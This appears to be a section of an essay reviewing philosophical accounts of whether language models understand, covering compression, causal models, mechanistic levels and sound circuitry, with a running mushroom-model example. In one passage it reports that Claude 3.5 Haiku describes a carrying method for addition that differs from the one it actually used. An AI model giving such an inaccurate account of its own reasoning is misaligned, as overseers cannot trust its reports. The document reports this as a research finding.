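Human-like typicality judgements are neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding birds. An ornithologist who has spent her life in Antarctica might consider the penguin the best example of a bird. Her typicality ratings would agree poorly with those of Rosch's students, but she would still understand birds far better than they do. A spreadsheet of the students' ratings would agree with them perfectly without understanding birds at all.

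The ornithologist's concept may still be human in more important ways. She knows, for example, that birds are alive and that their wings explain how they fly. If so, the premise is about this kind of knowledge, which typicality correlations don't measure.

The premise is more plausible for understanding people. If a friend says a bird has got into her kitchen, you should expect something like a sparrow. A system that considers an ostrich just as likely has misunderstood her. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) separates whether a model understands human language from whether this gives it an understanding of the world. Typicality matters more to understanding language. Even there, the system only has to know what people expect. It doesn't have to organise its own concepts the same way, just as you can learn which birds people in another country consider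 typical without changing which ones seem typical to you.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a model's strategy as incompetent because it differs from ours. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes one such unfamiliar strategy. When Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes eight months after June, it turns June into 6, adds 8 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. It does the addition with the same 28 neurons that it uses for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Many people would count through the calendar instead, but that difference would be an odd reason to deny that the model can add months.

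### Understanding as compression

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin wrote that "comprehension is compression". Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, turns this idea into a definition. One person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she has a representation and a way of using it that together meet these conditions:

- They generate more information of a kind that is useful in that context.
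- They let her tell which information is relevant.
- The representation is accurate.
- It has a shorter description.

Wilkenfeld describes a fellow student who memorised an entire logic proof for an exam. If he had forgotten one step, he could not have continued. A logician remembers the main idea and the rules, and can rebuild the rest.

The representation also has to be usable by the person or model that has it. Someone who only knows which button starts a prediction program doesn't understand much, because the program works out the predictions. Similarly, logicians can write all of basic logic with a single connective, but this economy doesn't help most people, who would have to memorise proofs in that system. For the same reason, the model that predicted orbits would get little credit for any information about forces that it couldn't use itself, even if researchers could.

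Wilkenfeld measures compression by adding the length of a general rule to the length of whatever the rule leaves unexplained. Suppose about half of 1,000 mushrooms are poisonous, and you want to record which ones. A list takes about 1,000 bits. If you can see which mushrooms have rings, you could instead write down that the ringed ones are poisonous, which might take 50 bits. Three exceptions would add about 10 bits each, for a total of about 80. You can also apply the rule to new mushrooms that aren't on the list.

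This is different from the score $\mathcal{L}$, which measures how well clusters summarise embeddings. A model could have a low $\mathcal{L}$ without having a compact rule for anything, so we can't use the score to judge whether the model understands in Wilkenfeld's sense.

The main objection is that some compression brings no insight. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) gives the example of Tycho Brahe's records of the planets, which Kepler reduced to three laws. A clever stenographer could also shorten the records by abbreviating recurring words, but would understand the planets no better.

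Wilkenfeld anticipates a version of this objection and replies that his definition concerns people, who can rarely make use of compression based on patterns of symbols. But he adds that such compression would be a fine way for a computer to store a proof. His reply therefore doesn't answer the objection for language models, which might compress text in Kepler's way, the stenographer's way or both.

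Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression is only the "shadow" of understanding. In their view, you understand a subject if you have a mental model of how its parts depend on each other. The model lets you predict things, and you don't need to store what you can predict. This explains why understanding and compression usually go together, even though they are different. It also suggests that success in new cases is better evidence of understanding than a short code for old ones. You can use Kepler's laws to predict where Mars will be next year, which you can't do with the stenographer's shorthand.

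### Other kinds of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) set a more demanding standard for human understanding in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*. They hold that this understanding rests on concepts, meaning mental models that include causes. Such models let people generalise from little data, answer what-if questions, test ideas by intervening and explain what they know. Wilkenfeld disagrees that causes are essential, since people understand mathematics, where nothing causes anything else.

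BERT almost matched people on a test of whether a statement fits an argument, but words such as "not" helped it pick the right answers. When researchers removed these cues, BERT did little better than guessing.

However, Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that AI may have produced new kinds of understanding, different from people's and suited to different problems, as species are suited to different environments. They expect large statistical models to do best where a problem calls for huge amounts of recorded knowledge, and people to do best where knowledge is limited and causes are clear. The new mathematics that models produced in 2026 fits this division poorly because nobody had recorded the answers, although mathematics doesn't test knowledge of causes either.

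*Understanding Understanding* (2024) notes that Mitchell and Krakauer neither define understanding nor give a way to evaluate it. This gap is serious because, without a standard, someone could also call BERT's reliance on the word "not" a new kind of understanding. The obvious objection is that this reliance failed as soon as the test changed, so success in new cases is again the evidence to look for.

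### Levels of understanding inside a model

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from what researchers have found inside networks. They distinguish three levels:

| Level | What the model has | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | A feature that unites different appearances of one thing | A Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet |
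| State of the world | Links between features that represent facts, which it may update as things change | A network that tracks an Othello board |
| Principled | A compact procedure that replaces many memorised cases | A network that learned modular addition |

The bridge feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. When researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, so the feature affected what the model wrote. A feature can qualify at this level without responding more strongly to typical examples, so a bird feature that responded equally to robins and penguins would qualify.

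The Othello network was trained only on lists of moves, but researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from its activity with near-perfect accuracy once they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". When they altered this internal board, the network chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. This is strong evidence that it used the board to choose moves. It doesn't show that the network could use the board for other purposes, and the Othello models that Vafa and colleagues retrained for other purposes did badly at them.

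The addition network learned sums that start again from 0 after 112, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. At first it memorised the examples, but after about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. It had learned to treat numbers as angles and add them by turning around a circle. On a circle that turns once, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours about 0.998, so the network combined five circles turning at different speeds to separate them. This is the clearest case of a network replacing memorised facts with a principle, but the network was tiny and did nothing else, and researchers had to penalise large weights to get the result.

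Beckmann and Queloz call such understanding "crystallised", because it stays fixed after training. "Fluid" understanding means finding a new principle on the spot, as in the ARC-AGI puzzles, where a solver infers a rule from a few examples. They wrote that this is usually harder for language models than for people, but that has changed quickly. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, according to the paper by Chollet and colleagues that introduced the test. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

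### Many mechanisms at once

A model may have a good procedure and still give a bad answer, because it runs many mechanisms in parallel, which Queloz and Beckmann call polyphony. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by using one pathway to estimate that the answer is near 92 and another to work out that it ends in 5, which together give 95. When asked how it did the sum, it gives the school method of adding the ones and carrying, which works but isn't the method it used.

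On the polyphony account, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if its output comes from "sound circuitry", meaning internal parts that mirror whatever matters for the task. The model must have this circuitry and apply it correctly to the case, and the circuitry must control the output. This account distinguishes the depth of a model's understanding, which is how accurate and general the circuitry is, from its hold, which is how reliably the circuitry controls the output.

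GPT-4o wrote a poem that was supposed to rhyme ABAB but didn't, which Mancoridis and colleagues took as a sign that its understanding was an illusion. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the model could explain the scheme and recognise its mistake, so it had some understanding that didn't control its writing. They concede that the model's behaviour can't show whether the right circuitry was missing, unused or overruled, so this is only a possible explanation.

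Better evidence comes from a network that learned to predict taxi routes in Manhattan. It made impossible turns on difficult routes, and Vafa and colleagues concluded that it was far from recovering the true street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague then found an accurate map inside it. The errors came from a weak mechanism for locating the taxi on the map.

Good performance can make a model seem to understand more than it does. Researchers trained GPT-2 to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and it did so reliably. But it relied partly on which actors the reviews named, and changing an actor's name often reversed its classification.

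### Different verdicts on the same model

Suppose a language model advises mushroom pickers. It predicts text about mushrooms well, but nothing inside it matches people's judgements of which mushrooms are typical. When pickers describe species that nobody has written about, it correctly identifies the poisonous ones.

Freeborn's standard for understanding is deliberately broad enough to cover machines. A system understands some property of a thing if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, stays reliably connected to the thing and supports prediction. He argues that neural networks often meet this standard but that their understanding is "fractured". Their internal variables don't match the natural ones, and they rely on many local rules rather than a few general principles. He leaves language models for separate treatment, but the standard is easy to apply to the one considered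 here.

Some sceptics would deny that the model understands, whatever it could do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's argument that a system whose symbols refer only to other symbols is like someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Bender and Koller applied this reasoning to language models in 2020 and concluded that a system cannot learn meaning from any amount of text.

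| Account | Does the model understand mushrooms? | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding is compression | Yes, to some degree, if the account covers machines | Finding that it relies on a vast store of separate cases |
| Human understanding needs causal models | Perhaps in a nonhuman way | Correct answers about what would happen if a mushroom lost its toxin |
| Levels of understanding | At least at the conceptual level, if it has suitable features | Finding a general procedure for recognising poison |
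| Sound circuitry | Only where such circuitry controls its answers | Finding that it relies on an accidental cue |
| Systematic understanding | Yes, though probably fractured | Finding that it succeeded by luck or memorisation |
| Text alone can't teach meaning | No | Experience of mushrooms, for example through a camera |

The accounts differ most if the model uses thousands of narrow rules that work well together. On Wilkenfeld's definition, it would understand less than a system that got the same answers from one short rule. Queloz and Beckmann could still credit it with understanding, because they hold that crude rules can be sound as a group when they correct each other. Mitchell and Krakauer would probably consider this unlike human understanding, however well it worked.

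None of these verdicts would change if models judged typicality as people do. Even the sceptics' argument doesn't depend on such judgements, since a model could learn from text alone which mushrooms people consider typical. These accounts therefore don't support the premise that understanding requires human-like concepts, at least if "human-like" means what the embedding studies measured.

### Facts and words

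Researchers could settle several factual disagreements about the mushroom model by testing whether it succeeds in another wood, whether its verdict depends on the ring, and whether it answers what-if questions correctly. If two people agreed on all of this and still disagreed about whether the model understands, they would be disagreeing about what "understand" means.

Surveys tend to mix disagreement about what models will be able to do with disagreement about what counts as understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 poll of 480 language researchers, in which 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language "in some non-trivial sense". The researchers may have split because they expected different things from future models or because they had different ideas of what counts as non-trivial.

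Queloz and Beckmann argue that the question of whether models understand is more than verbal. A doctor who gets an unusual diagnosis from a model has to decide whether to trust it. Benchmark scores aren't enough to decide this, because her patient's case may be unlike the ones in the benchmark. She needs to know whether the model used the connections between the disease, its causes and its symptoms to reach the diagnosis. They argue that anyone who tries to distinguish models that do this from models that don't, without using the word "understanding", ends up reinventing the concept.

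The argument is convincing about what the doctor needs to know, but less convincing about how to use the word "understanding". If she knew which connections the model had used and how reliably it used them, she could decide how much to trust it without settling whether it understood.

The word "understand" also covers things that none of these tests address. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from the understanding people get by living in a body. None of the evidence here counts for or against conscious experience in language models.

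Similarity to human concepts may still matter for explanation. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann suggest that people prefer a few simple principles partly because they have to demonstrate their competence to others and teach what they know. A model trained only to predict faces no such pressure, so it may develop "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated for anyone to follow. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines "alien concepts" as machine concepts that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. Explaining models by studying their internals depends on the conjecture that few such concepts, if any, are vital to what models do.
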